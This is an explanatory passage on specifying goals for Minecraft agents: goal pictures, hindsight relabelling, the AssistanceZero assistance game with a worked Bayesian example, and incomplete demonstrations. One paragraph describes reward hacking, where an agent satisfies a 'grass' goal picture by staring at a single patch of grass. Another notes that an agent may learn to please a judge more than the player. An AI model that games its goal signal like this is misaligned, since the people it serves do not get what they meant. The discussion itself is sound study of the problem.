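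Pantograph reports that Pan can fight monsters, explore to find particular objects, get through difficult jumping courses and build structures. Pan's goal pictures include a small tower, an extended stone wall, a wooden floor and a field that the agent has to harvest and replant. Pantograph did not train Pan specifically on any of these goals. This is an advance on VPT, which needed more training for each new goal.

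The results are better evidence of the range of Pan's abilities than of its reliability. Alex describes creating test environments after training to look for interesting things the model could do, and says the model is much less consistent than the conventional programs that control game characters. Searching for interesting successes can show that an agent has an ability, but not how often it would succeed at a goal someone else chose.

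An agent given a picture as its goal can tell when it has reached that goal by comparing the picture with what it sees. But the picture can leave out the purpose of the goal. Pantograph's report discusses reward hacking, which could happen with goal pictures. If the goal is to get out of the snow and the picture shows grass, an agent might find one patch of grass in a snowy field and look straight down at it.

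Hindsight also leaves the choice of goal to the user. During training, the program can pick later frames automatically, and Alex says nobody needs to select good ones by hand. After training, the user has to provide a picture of what they want, which is easy for a village that already exists but harder for a house nobody has built.

### Helping with a hidden plan

A person who can't easily describe or picture a goal may still be able to start working towards it. In an assistance game, a person and an agent pursue the same goal, but only the person knows what it is. *AssistanceZero* (2025) introduces a version in Minecraft in which an assistant helps someone build a structure. The goal is a grid that specifies the block for each position. The builder can see this grid, but the assistant has to infer it from the builder's actions.

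Each of the 400 positions can hold any of ten kinds of block, so there are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The agent in the maze could list its possible goals and calculate the probability of each, but no computer could list this many. A practical assistant can instead estimate which block is likely to belong in each position.

A smaller example shows how an assistant can help before it is certain what the builder wants. Suppose the builder is equally likely to want a hut or a tower. Both need a foundation, so the assistant can start digging immediately. Now suppose one block belongs in the hut but not in the tower, and placing it earns 1 point if it is correct and loses 1 point if the builder has to remove it. Placing the block gains nothing on average, so the assistant should wait.

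The builder then places a different block, a move with a probability of 30% if the goal is the hut and 1% if it is the tower. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the hut rises to 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.01), or about 97%. Placing the first block now gains 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94 points on average, so the assistant should place it. *AssistanceZero* also gives digging a foundation as an example of help that requires very little knowledge of the goal.

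The researchers paired assistants with a simulated builder that had learned by imitation, and tested them on structures that had not appeared in training. With one version of the assistant, the pair completed 80.2% of the goal on average. The builder took 158 actions, and the assistant contributed 27.3% of the goal, about a third of what they finished together. As in *Overcooked*, such results depend on how closely the simulated partner resembles real people.

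The builder's actions also give the assistant evidence about the goal, including when to stop. If the builder removes a block that the assistant has just placed, the block was probably wrong. If the builder looks over the house and adds nothing more, the house may be finished. The assistant can revise its estimate of the goal during the game, while an agent given a fixed picture of the goal can't discover that the user chose the wrong picture.

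However, the builder in this game has a complete plan from the start. People often build without one, and may decide on a second floor only after seeing the first. An assistant that assumes a fixed plan could take a change of mind as a sign of an earlier error, or fill in the rest of the house before the person has decided what they want.

### A house without a roof

A player in the house-building task might put up four walls and then press Escape to leave for an appointment. The recording would look like a successful demonstration, because the player ended it by hand.

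When a player leaves a house without a roof, a behaviour cloning agent trained on that demonstration gets one more example of stopping there. This hardly matters if most players finish their houses, but if many give up at the same point, the agent will learn to give up there too. A judge comparing videos would probably prefer a house with a roof, so a reward model trained on enough such judgements could teach the agent to continue. The agent would then build what the judge prefers, which may differ from what the player prefers.

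With hindsight relabelling, the roofless house becomes another goal the agent can learn to reach. This is harmless unless a user supplies a similar picture and expects the agent to add the roof. An assistant working beside the player might predict the roof from the walls and start building it after the player left. If the player had wanted an open courtyard, the assistant would learn of its mistake only when the player came back.
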